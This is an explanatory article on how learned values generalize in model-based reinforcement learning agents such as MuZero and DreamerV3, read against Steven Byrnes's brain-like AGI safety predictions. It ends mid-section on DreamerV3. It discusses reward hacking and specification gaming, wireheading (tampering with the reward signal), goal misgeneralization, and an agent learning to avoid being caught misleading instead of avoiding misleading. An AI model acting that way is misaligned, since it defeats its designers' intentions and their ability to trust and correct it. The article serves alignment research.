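# What model-based reinforcement learning agents show about how learned values generalize

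## What brain-like AGI proposals predict about learned values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent tries actions, without a list of correct moves, and shifts its behaviour towards those that bring reward. Most such agents also learn to estimate how much reward a situation will lead to. This estimate, called the value function, plays roughly the part that desires play in a person. Because the agent learns it from limited experience, the value function can track something other than what the designer intended.

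Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual work humans can do, to have the same basic parts. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has described such a system and warned of several ways its learned values could go wrong. That system does not exist yet, but simpler agents with a reward function, a learned model of the world and a learned value function do, and experiments on them can check at least some of his warnings.

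### How an agent comes to value things

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop. At each step, the agent observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new situation. The reward function, which the designer writes or the environment fixes, is the rule that scores each step. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Bista stresses that, unlike in ordinary prediction, the agent's own actions influence the data it will see later. For example, an agent that never opens a door gets no evidence about the value of the room behind it.

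An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly at most tasks, so designers have it maximize the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

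The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it goes on following its policy. Reward is what the agent gets now, and value is a forecast. Agents usually learn the forecast by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate in the light of the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and η is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that each update corrects. Suppose the agent values a state at 0.50, moves to a state it values at 0.80, and collects no reward on the way. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The error is 0.22, and with η = 0.1 the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 0.522.

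Because the target contains an estimate, value spreads backwards from where reward arrives. *Reinforcement Learning* shows this in a corridor three cells long with a reward of 1 at the end, where γ is 0.9 and each correction moves the estimate all the way to its target. After the agent's first success, the last step has a value of 1. On the next pass the middle step gets a value of 0.9, and on the pass after that the first step gets 0.81.

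The agent can keep its values in a table when the corridor is this small. A video game has far too many possible screens for that, so modern agents use a neural network. Updating the value of one situation adjusts the network's parameters, which also changes the values of many others, including ones the agent has never seen. Experience directly constrains only the values of situations the agent has visited, and the rest depend on how the network generalizes.

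In an actor-critic agent, the value function is the critic, and its estimates help train the policy, which is the actor. A model-free agent can learn with only these two parts. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and uses it to plan ahead or to generate imagined practice. Researchers usually add a world model because model-free methods may need a great deal of real interaction to find a good policy. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, an agent that plays board games and Atari. MuZero belongs to a family of model-based agents whose models are trained to predict value instead of reproducing the screen.

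When an agent has a world model, its value function must also rate situations the model has only predicted. Many model-based agents learn to predict the reward too, and these reward predictions can be wrong even where the reward function is right.

### Byrnes's proposal

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the human brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and "learns from scratch", a phrase Byrnes uses for any randomly initialized learning algorithm and any memory that starts out empty. The Steering Subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

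In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would write the steering part. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes's announcement of the revision, describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, where programmers can put whatever they want. Everything else that matters for motivation would be learned. The world model would build its own concepts by predicting the next sensory input, and the value function would learn which of those concepts lead to reward.

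This value function rates thoughts, broadly defined to include plans, memories and expectations. In Byrnes's running example, an agent eats a slice of cake. The taste sets off an innate reward, and the concept active at that moment, something like "me eating this cake", acquires value. Much later, the idea of phoning the bakery seems attractive because it brings the same concept to mind. The agent can keep or drop the plan before acting on it.

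*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of learning that happen side by side, learning about the world and updating desires. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala acquires a belief but no new desire, while someone who tries a new activity and loves it acquires a desire. Decisions depend on both beliefs and desires, so a bad decision can come from a false belief, a misplaced desire, or both.

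The proposal combines a hypothesis about the brain with a forecast about engineering. Byrnes calls the algorithm a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. According to a broadly sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk, the theory is far from validated in its details, but its high-level picture overlaps with machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun's proposed route to AGI. Byrnes does sometimes argue from existing agents, remarking for example that MuZero would emit random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero, and would never start fighting for justice.

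### Inner and outer alignment

*The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026), the tenth post in the series and the central one here, divides alignment, the problem of giving an AGI the motivations its designers intended, into two parts. Outer alignment holds when the reward function gives high reward for satisfying the designer's intention and low reward otherwise. Inner alignment holds when the value function rates plans in line with the reward they would bring if carried out. Byrnes took both terms from an earlier debate about agents built entirely by an evolution-like search, and warns that the details differ there.

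Failures of outer alignment are usually called specification gaming. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent collected points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. Designers who see this behavior change the reward function or the environment and train again, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". An agent in a published paper has probably been through several rounds of this loop, so well-behaved published agents are weak evidence of how often a first attempt at a reward function goes wrong.

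Goal misgeneralization is the common name for an inner failure in which an agent competently pursues the wrong thing although its reward was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that receives reward if and only if it collects a coin but learns to go to the end of the level. Experiments with the game CoinRun have produced this result. The paper also notes that faulty specification and faulty generalization can occur together.

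Perfect inner alignment would also be a problem. A value function that forecast reward perfectly would give a very high rating to hacking into the reward signal and setting it to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. Byrnes treats this as a catch-22 and proposes instead that an update to the value function is good if it brings the agent's ratings closer to the designer's intention, whether or not it improves the forecast of reward.

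### Predictions that experiments can check

Byrnes wrote these warnings about AGI, so testing them on a game-playing agent requires restating them. The most basic warning is that many value functions fit the same history of rewards. For example, in a corridor game that pays 1 for reaching a coin, the coin might lie against the right-hand wall in every training level. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of a position k steps from the coin is 0.9 to the power k − 1. In these levels, a value function based on distance to the wall gives the same values as one based on distance to the coin. Both have a temporal-difference error of zero, so the learning rule doesn't change either one.

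Suppose the coin is now two steps to the agent's left and the wall is five steps to its right. A value function based on the coin gives a value of 1 for a step left and 0.81 for a step right. One based on the wall gives 0.59 and 0.73, so the agent walks away from the coin. Byrnes's own example is the difference between a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying. A value function that assigns value to the arrival of reward itself fits any history.

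The argument implies that rival value functions exist, but not which one a network will learn. Byrnes discusses a more hopeful picture from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, in which the intended concept is simpler than its rivals, so training with some noise would tend to find it. Byrnes doubts that intended concepts are generally simpler. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because other people's annoyance is the more immediate signal. To test this, researchers could train several copies of an agent on levels where two features always occur together, then separate the features and see which one the values follow. If the agents consistently picked the intended feature with nothing in the data to favour it, that would support Wentworth's view.

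Another prediction is that only concepts already in the world model can acquire value, because the value function can attribute a reward only to those concepts. Byrnes calls this attribution "credit assignment". If no concept in the model matches the reward function, the credit goes to something else. Even a model that has the right concepts can apply the wrong one. For example, if Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her twin Jessa, that person will become wary of Jessa.

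Researchers can test whether an artificial agent's world model represents the intended feature by training a small classifier to read it from the latent state, the internal vector in which the model summarizes the situation. If even a strong classifier fails, the value function is very unlikely to be using the feature, and the prediction is that the agent has learned to value some correlate that the vector does contain. Success is weaker evidence, because the vector may contain the feature without the value function using it.

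The order in which an agent learns concepts should also affect what it values. Once one concept predicts reward well, the error term in the temporal-difference rule shrinks towards zero, so an equally predictive concept learned later gets no credit. If a designer introduces the intended feature only after the agent has learned to value a proxy, the proxy should therefore be hard to replace, unless training includes cases where the two predict different rewards.

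Byrnes also expects values to be least reliable for new plans. A capable agent will think of inventions, or of ways to tamper with its own reward, that resemble nothing in its past. The value function then matches parts of the new thought to old thoughts for which it has data. If he is right, the gap between the value an agent assigns and the return it gets should widen as situations move away from the training data, and a gap that stayed constant would count against his prediction.

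A change in the world model can also leave old values without a clear meaning, a problem usually called an ontological crisis. For example, a person may want to get into heaven and then stop believing that heaven exists. Byrnes imagines an AGI with the goal "do what the human wants". The goal seems clear while the AGI models a human as a single rational being, but much less clear once the model includes contradictory wishes and a brain made of neurons. An experimenter could approximate this by freezing an agent's value function while its world model keeps learning, then checking whether the value function still gives the same ratings to the same things in the environment. If the value function keeps learning too, it may correct its errors as they arise, which would hide the effect.

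The last prediction is about how long value learning continues. Byrnes calls the updating of desires "sculpting" and argues that each further round brings the value function closer to the reward function, including its loopholes. Too much sculpting ("over-sculpting") pushes the agent towards specification gaming, while too little leaves goal misgeneralization and two related problems. The first is path-dependence, where the final values depend on what the agent happened to learn early, perhaps even on the random seed. The second is that fuzzy concepts such as "human flourishing" may extend to new situations in ways that no human would endorse, which Byrnes considers more serious.

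One could test this by giving agents a reward function with a known loophole and varying how long their value functions keep learning. Other things equal, agents should use the loophole more often the longer their value functions learn. Agents whose value learning stopped early should instead still pursue proxies they learned before it stopped. The experiment works only if the agents come across the loophole, either in the environment or in their models' predictions. Byrnes does not think stopping all value updates at a fixed time would solve the problem, and he offers no resolution of the dilemma.

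### Errors about what will happen

The inner-alignment part of the January 2026 post lists ambiguous rewards, credit-assignment failures, ontological crises, and agents that manipulate themselves or their own training. It does not list agents that exploit errors in predicted dynamics (what will follow from an action). Byrnes says the list is not comprehensive, so the omission does not mean he denies that this failure can happen.

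The passage on new plans comes closest, but it concerns a different fault. A robot might plan to reach its charger by rolling down a staircase. If its world model correctly predicts that the robot will be broken at the bottom, but its value function rates this outcome highly because the charger is so near, the rating is wrong. If the world model instead predicts that the robot will land intact beside the charger, the value function is right to rate that outcome highly, but the prediction is wrong.

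Novelty and planning each make both faults more likely. Planning does so because an agent that picks the highest-scoring of many plans will tend to pick plans whose scores are too high by mistake. Read strictly, Byrnes's definition of inner alignment also covers the robot with the false prediction, since the value of its plan will not match the eventual reward. But none of the listed causes explains this mismatch, and the direct fix is to correct the world model.

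*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this failure, model exploitation, a formal definition. Write J_T(π) for the expected return of policy π in a world that obeys the transition rules T. Let T be the true rules and T′ the agent's model of them. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In words, π is actually the better policy, but the model ranks π′ above it under the same reward function. Reward hacking is defined the same way, except that the transition rules are fixed and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Because only the ranking matters, a model that overestimated the value of every policy by the same amount would do no harm by this standard.

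### Telling four outcomes apart

An agent's learned values can track the intended concept, or the agent can show goal misgeneralization, specification gaming or model exploitation. The table lists what an observer would expect to see in the pure form of each outcome.

| Outcome | Reward actually received | Designer's aim | Forecast of events | Change that should alter the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
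| Values track the intended concept | High | Met | Sound | Moving the intended feature |
| Goal misgeneralization | Low once proxy and intended concept separate | Missed | Sound | Moving the proxy |
| Specification gaming | High | Missed | Sound | Closing the loophole and training further |
| Model exploitation | Lower than another available policy would bring | Usually missed | Wrong about the chosen policy or its rivals | Replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones |

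The score alone reveals little about why an agent behaved as it did. A high score can come from an agent that does what its designer wanted or from one that has found a loophole. A low score can come from goal misgeneralization, model exploitation or plain incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reserves the term "goal misgeneralization" for agents that keep their capabilities in unfamiliar situations but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the agent have the capabilities needed for the intended goal and that its behaviour fit some other goal. An agent that falls into every pit on the way to the coin meets neither condition.

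An agent that runs past a coin to the end of the level may value the end of the level, may value coins but wrongly predict that one lies ahead, or may be unable to make the jump that the coin requires. The last explanation is less likely if the agent clears difficult obstacles on its way, particularly if they demand the same kind of jump. To separate the other two, an experimenter can let the agent plan again with the real game in place of its learned model. If it then turns back for the coin, its predictions were at fault. If it still runs to the end, its values are the more likely cause.

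A more direct check, which involves no planning, is to show the value function real screens that differ only in where the coin is and record whether its ratings change. Byrnes's predictions are about the value function, but the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* is about behaviour and does not require the agent to represent any goal internally. An actor can pursue a proxy while its critic rates the situation correctly, or the reverse, so behaviour alone is only indirect evidence about Byrnes's predictions.

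*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for every case of model exploitation, some other reward function would produce the same mistaken preference between two policies in an agent with a perfect model of the world. An observer who sees only which policy the agent prefers therefore cannot tell whether the agent has false beliefs or the wrong goal. To find out, the observer would need to examine the agent's predictions or intervene to correct them.

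Model-based agents make such access easier because they keep some of their parts separate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model and scores the results with a learned reward model. It argues that a better transition model would probably make the agent more competent in new situations. By the same reasoning, a better transition model would not correct a reward model that scores the wrong thing, and might help the agent get the wrong thing more efficiently.

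Some cases are hard to classify as either goal misgeneralization or specification gaming, even with full access. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats tampering with the reward signal (wireheading) as a kind of goal misgeneralization, while Byrnes classifies it as specification gaming. This disagreement mostly doesn't arise in game environments, because the agent can't reach the code that computes its score.

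## MuZero: values over a model that predicts only rewards, values and moves

MuZero is a convenient first test of these predictions because researchers have analyzed trained copies to find out where their forecasts fail. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in November 2019. Without access to the rules, it played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had them. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score.

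MuZero's world model learns to predict only the reward an action will bring, the value of the situation that follows, and the move the agent will favour there. Unlike the world model of DreamerV3, a later agent, it does not learn to reproduce what the agent sees.

### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero consists of three neural networks. The representation network, h, turns recent observations into a latent state, s₀. In Go the input is the last eight board positions, and in Atari it is the last 32 screens with the actions that led to them. The dynamics network, g, takes a latent state and a possible action and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network, f, takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which is a probability for each move:

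s₀ = h(observations)
(r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁)
(p₁, v₁) = f(s₁)

Once h has encoded the real screen as a latent state, MuZero can predict future rewards and values without any more screens. To evaluate "left, left, jump", it applies g three times to get the predicted rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, then applies f to the last latent state to get its value, v₃. The estimate for the plan is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v₃.

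There are far too many sequences to evaluate them all, so MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures one branch at a time. Each pass, or simulation, starts from the present latent state and follows actions down the tree until it reaches one that it has not tried. There MuZero runs g and f once, adds the new state to the tree, and updates the average value of every action on the path. At each state on the way down, the search takes the action with the highest

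Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average return the search has found after that action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N is the number of times the search has taken the action, and c starts at about 1.25 and rises very slowly. P, the policy prior, is the probability that f gives the action before any search.

The prior has a large effect on which actions MuZero's search tries. Suppose 49 passes have all taken one action, with an average value of 0.5, and a second action has never been visited, so its Q is still at its starting value of 0. If the prior gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the first action scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.99 × 7/50, or 0.67, and the second scores 1.25 × 0.01 × 7, or 0.09. With a prior of 0.5 for each, the second would score 4.38, so the search would have tried it long before. MuZero ran 50 passes per move in Atari and 800 in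 board games, then chose a move according to how often the search had visited each one.

MuZero's search checks for illegal moves only at the first step. Deeper in the tree, it can consider placing a stone on an occupied point or continuing after the game ends. The search relies on the networks having learned that such moves never happen.

### What the loss leaves free

To train the networks, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of its own play. It encodes the first observation and then applies g with the actions that it actually took, for K = 5 steps. At each step it compares three predictions with the record:

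loss = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error], for k = 0 to K,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The target for the reward is the reward that arrived. The target for the policy is the share of visits that the search gave to each move at that point in the game. In Atari, the target for the value is the sum of the real rewards over the next several steps plus the search's own estimate of what would follow. In board games it is the final result.

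This loss doesn't compare the latent state with the true state of the game, or require that the screen can be reconstructed from it. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". The latent state that g predicts for three steps ahead also doesn't have to match the one that h produces from the real screen at that step. *UniZero* (2024) describes this mismatch as a source of unstable planning, and some later agents add a loss term to keep the two states aligned.

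This freedom matters for Byrnes's claim that only concepts already in the world model can acquire value. The AGI he imagines would build its concepts by predicting sensory input, so it would learn many unrelated to reward. Training pushes MuZero to represent a feature only if the feature helps to predict rewards, values or moves. A feature that didn't affect any of these in training may be missing from the latent state when it later becomes relevant.

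The loss also has a fault unrelated to missing features. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss can favour wrong values when the world model is stochastic, meaning that it samples one of several possible outcomes. For example, a coin toss might lead to a state worth 1 on heads and a state worth 0 on tails. If the real toss comes up heads while the model samples tails, the loss pulls the value of the tails state towards 1. Over many tosses, both values drift towards 0.5, even if the model's probabilities are perfect and data are plentiful. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its deterministic model predicts a single next state, for which 0.5 is the right value.

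### Value equivalence and the missing door

A model can be wrong about a great deal and still give the right values. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) defined a model as value equivalent to the environment if both produce the same one-step value updates for given sets of policies and value functions. As these sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect one is left.

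A simpler condition came from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*. It drops the set of functions and requires only that, for every policy π in a set Π,

value of π in the model = value of π in the environment, from every state.

Many imperfect models can meet this condition even when Π contains every possible policy. One model in the 2021 paper, trained on a small four-room grid, predicted that the agent would move diagonally, which the real grid does not allow. The errors cancelled out, so every policy still had its correct value in the model.

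If Π is small, the model can make errors that matter. Suppose an agent is in a room with a coin three steps to its right and a closed door on its left. It could reach another coin behind the door in two steps, by opening the door and then walking through. Either coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and γ is 0.9. The agent has always walked right, and its model represents the door as part of the wall.

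| Policy | Value in the environment | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Walk right | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Use the door | 0.90 | 0 |

This model is value equivalent for the set of policies that contains only "walk right". It predicts that policy's value perfectly, so minimizing the training loss does not change it. But it ranks the two policies in the wrong order, which meets the formal definition of model exploitation. The error comes from the agent's false belief about a door, not from its goal, since it values coins correctly.

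The model could also make the opposite error and predict a coin behind the door when the room is empty. "Walk right" would still have its correct value and the loss would still be zero. This error is easier to correct, because a search that finds the predicted coin will sooner or later send the agent through the door, and the recording will then correct the model. An agent that underrates the door may eventually go through it by random exploration, but a low policy prior makes that slow.

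The 2021 paper generalizes this argument. A model that is value equivalent for all deterministic policies is good enough to plan optimally. If even one policy is left out, the guarantee fails, because that policy may be the only optimal one. Grimm and colleagues showed that, for a simplified form of MuZero's loss and under a mild smoothness assumption, reducing the loss also reduces the value error for one policy, the agent's current one. They then added the value functions of the agent's past policies to the loss, and the median Atari score rose by a small but significant amount.

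### Forecasts for familiar and unfamiliar actions

The theory leaves open how accurate a real MuZero model is. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved copies of each agent as it learned. To test a copy, they took a real state and a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards that the model predicted, and compared the result with the actual total from the environment. The predicted total did not use the value network, so the test measures errors in the learned dynamics and rewards.

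They first tested the agent's own policy. The model's errors were close to zero for the next few steps but grew steadily with the length of the forecast. The longest forecasts covered ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, no longer than the stretches the models had trained on. MuZero's models are therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

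He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training. This pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent varies its play less as it learns, so its recordings contain fewer alternatives.

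No sensible player would choose many of those sequences, so a model's errors about them matter little. A more informative test measured how well each model could evaluate policies that the same agent adopted later in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy its agent was following at the time. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, many of which were better. An agent with such a model cannot find the better policy by planning more, because the model does not predict that the policy is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for good and bad play to earn different rewards.

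These are absolute errors, so they do not show whether the model ranked any two policies in the wrong order. Finding out whether the errors do harm requires letting the agent plan with the model.

### Search without the policy prior

He et al. did this by running the tree search with the learned model and again with the real environment's rules, each time trying both MuZero's policy prior and a uniform prior over actions. They also replaced the value network's estimates at the end of each branch with estimates from playing random moves inside the model, so that the network could not make up for the model's mistakes.

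With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than search with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior restored, enough search in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true rules. In Breakout it never improved on the prior.

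A prior makes any search more efficient by reducing the time spent on bad moves. He et al. found signs that in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is accurate. The prior learns to imitate the moves that the agent makes, and those are the moves for which the model has data. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, searches with the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual behaviour than searches without it, and the model's errors along their branches were smaller. Because the prior favours the agent's usual moves, an agent that has always walked right will spend almost none of its search on the door.

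A later experiment on a different kind of agent supports the view that missing data are the cause. *pico-WAM* (2026) tested a small world model on a block-moving task. When the model had learned only from expert demonstrations, the system did worse when it planned with the model than when it reacted without planning. Under random actions, the model's average error was larger than that of a baseline that ignored the actions. Adding recordings of the results of alternative actions cut the error in predicting the block roughly threefold and raised one planner's score from 43.8% to 78.4%.

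None of this tests the value network, which is what Byrnes's predictions are about. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) came closer in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They replaced the guided search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one step before looking any deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. It collapsed even when they also replaced the learned dynamics with the real simulator, which left the value function as the only learned part the search relied on.

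The simplest example of the problem is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has five actions, so five passes of breadth-first search try each action once, and the agent then picks the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy prior without search. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that the value function probably makes larger errors after moves that the agent seldom chooses. Byrnes's prediction about new plans would lead us to expect this.

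But even small errors can cause this collapse. MuZero's discount factor in Atari was 0.997, so when the only reward is far ahead, one wasted step lowers the true value by only 0.3%. An error of 1% can then rank a useless move above a good one. The collapse shows that the value function cannot rank unusual moves without help from the prior, but not that the agent has learned to value the wrong thing.

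### Why MuZero plays well anyway

MuZero succeeds even though its model is so unreliable away from familiar play, partly because a trained MuZero depends on planning less than one might expect. Hamrick and colleagues compared versions of the agent on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, a small version of Go and three tasks in which a simulated body had to run, stand or swing. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

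| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but none at test time | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the policy better moves to imitate and better games to learn from. In a separate comparison on seven of the tasks, excluding Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points. Test-time search was important in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright, but made little difference in most of the other tasks. Long searches of 625 passes scored a median of 4.7 points below the standard setting. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator added only about 2 points.

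He and colleagues saw a larger benefit from search over the course of training in their three environments, though they note that some of this benefit may come from the value network. They suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the policy and value networks a richer internal representation, and that it is of limited use for finding better plans.

In familiar environments, a trained policy already captures most of what search could add. Planning should help more in new ones. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small maze game, and tested them on mazes of a different type. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 passes, after which performance dropped sharply. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes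 would have achieved. With too many passes, these scores fell as well, which again suggests errors in the value function and the prior.

Another part of the explanation is that some errors cancel. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder, a network that learns to redraw the board or screen from the latent state. This changes the agent, because training now encourages the latent states to depict the game. The agents still played about as well as ordinary MuZero agents in most of the games. In Breakout, for example, the agent with a decoder scored 359, compared with 383 for the agent without one.

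The redrawn boards were mostly accurate and stayed so for several imagined moves before blurring. The Atari pictures were worse from the start. The ball was missing in Breakout, and the ghosts were smudged in Ms. Pacman. Errors grew as the agents predicted further ahead, especially past the five steps covered in training. The final agents also did worse on positions from their own earliest games, which no longer resembled their usual play.

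Guei and colleagues found illegal positions in MuZero's search tree for Gomoku, including one in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The board reconstructed from the latent state was blurred, but the value still correctly favoured Black. Values generally remained accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of a game. A latent state can therefore lose the details of the board but still encode who won, which is what the training loss optimizes for.

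Guei and colleagues then measured how value errors add up. In Go, the average value over 15 or 30 successive imagined moves was more accurate than the single values, because values that were too high offset others that were too low. Tree search relies on such averages, so it benefits too. In Gomoku and Pong, the errors levelled off. They conclude that planning can compensate for an inaccurate model.

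That conclusion holds for errors that scatter around the truth, but errors in the same direction do not cancel. If a model treats a door as a wall, it gives every plan through the door too low a value, and averaging the values of a thousand such plans does not reduce the error. Guei and colleagues measured errors along moves that the agents had actually made, where the model is most accurate.

The compensation also has limits in practice. As searches grew, the agents got stronger at Go and Gomoku and stayed the same at Pong, but they got worse at Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of passes. Similarly, the original MuZero kept improving at Go with searches a hundred times longer than those it had trained with, but its Atari scores levelled off at about 100 passes. Recent work on other planners has found steeper declines. In one task in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*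 (2026), longer search cut the success rate from 56% to 28%, while the model predicted ever better results.

Success is also weak evidence that an agent ranks plans accurately. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that, after a wide search, the plan with the best score succeeded about as often as one picked at random from the final candidates. The search had already gathered good plans, so the final ranking added little.

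### New plans and intended concepts

These studies support Byrnes's expectation that an agent's evaluations become less reliable as plans become less familiar. Jinke He and colleagues found this pattern in predicted rewards, and Hamrick and colleagues found signs of it in the value function. The agents in both studies had correct reward functions. Training the model to predict observations too may not remove the pattern. When Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations, its model became slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved in much the same way. Jinke He and colleagues limit their conclusions to MuZero and suggest that richer training signals might help where data are scarce.

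The unfamiliar plans in these experiments were less novel than the inventions that worry Byrnes. An unlikely sequence of four actions in Lunar Lander is mostly a clumsy way to fire the same engines. MuZero's main protection, the policy prior, would be of little use with inventions. It avoids bad forecasts by keeping the search close to what the agent already does, and an agent that is valuable for its new ideas can't stay that close. If the agent relaxes the prior, it has to rely on its model and value function where both have had the least correction.

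The failures were also failures of competence. When free search broke down in Lunar Lander, the agent landed badly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal might have landed skilfully in the wrong place. The experiments were unlikely to reveal such a goal because they never separated what earned reward from what usually accompanies it. In Breakout, for instance, breaking bricks is both what the designer wants and what raises the score, in both training and testing.

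In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Anand, Walker and colleagues trained MuZero on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and tested it on new levels. It beat the best earlier agents with less than a sixth of their training data. Adding losses that trained the model to predict observations or its own future latent states improved it further. The same methods helped less when a simulated robot arm faced new tasks with new reward functions.

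In the standard version of CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the coin is always at the end of the level. A good score on new levels therefore cannot show whether MuZero values the coin or the end of the level.

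## DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4: values learned from imagined experience

DreamerV3 learns its values differently from MuZero. Its world model learns to reproduce what the agent observes, whether or not it is related to reward. Its value function then learns mostly from imagined situations that the world model generates. This design is closer than MuZero's to the system Byrnes proposes.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3. A later version of the paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), reported that the agent worked on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. These tasks ranged from simulated robots to Atari, where it beat MuZero with a fraction of the computing power. DreamerV3 was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without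 human examples or a series of progressively harder tasks.

### A model that redraws what the agent sees

The world model summarizes each situation in a latent state with two parts. The deterministic part, h, is a running memory. A recurrent network computes it from the previous latent state and the last action, and the same inputs always give the same result. The stochastic part, z, is a random draw that covers what the memory could not settle. If the agent breaks a block of stone in Minecraft, for example, h can carry the fact that it was digging with a stone pickaxe, and z can carry whatever turned out to lie behind the block. Researchers call this design a recurrent state-space model. With a prime for the next step and x for the observation:

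h′ = f(h, z, a)
z′ is drawn from q(z′ | h′, x′) when the agent has the real observation
z′ is drawn from p(z′ | h′) when the agent imagines

Three more networks take h and z as input. The decoder reconstructs the observation, the reward predictor estimates the reward, and the continuation predictor estimates whether the episode continues.

DreamerV3 trains all of this on recordings of its own play, 64 steps at a time. One part of the loss penalizes errors in the redrawn observation, the reward and the continuation. Two other terms reduce the gap between q, which uses the observation, and p, which does not. One trains p to match q, and the other, with a tenth of the weight, makes q easier to predict. Making q too easy to predict would lead the model to discard information, so both terms switch off once the gap is small enough.

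These terms keep DreamerV3's imagined latent states close to the ones it computes from real observations. The original MuZero's loss has no equivalent.

### Values from imagined rollouts

DreamerV3 trains its actor and critic on imagined sequences that start from latent states of recorded experience. The actor picks an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state and its reward. This repeats for 15 steps. The actor and critic use only latent states, so the decoder does not need to generate images.

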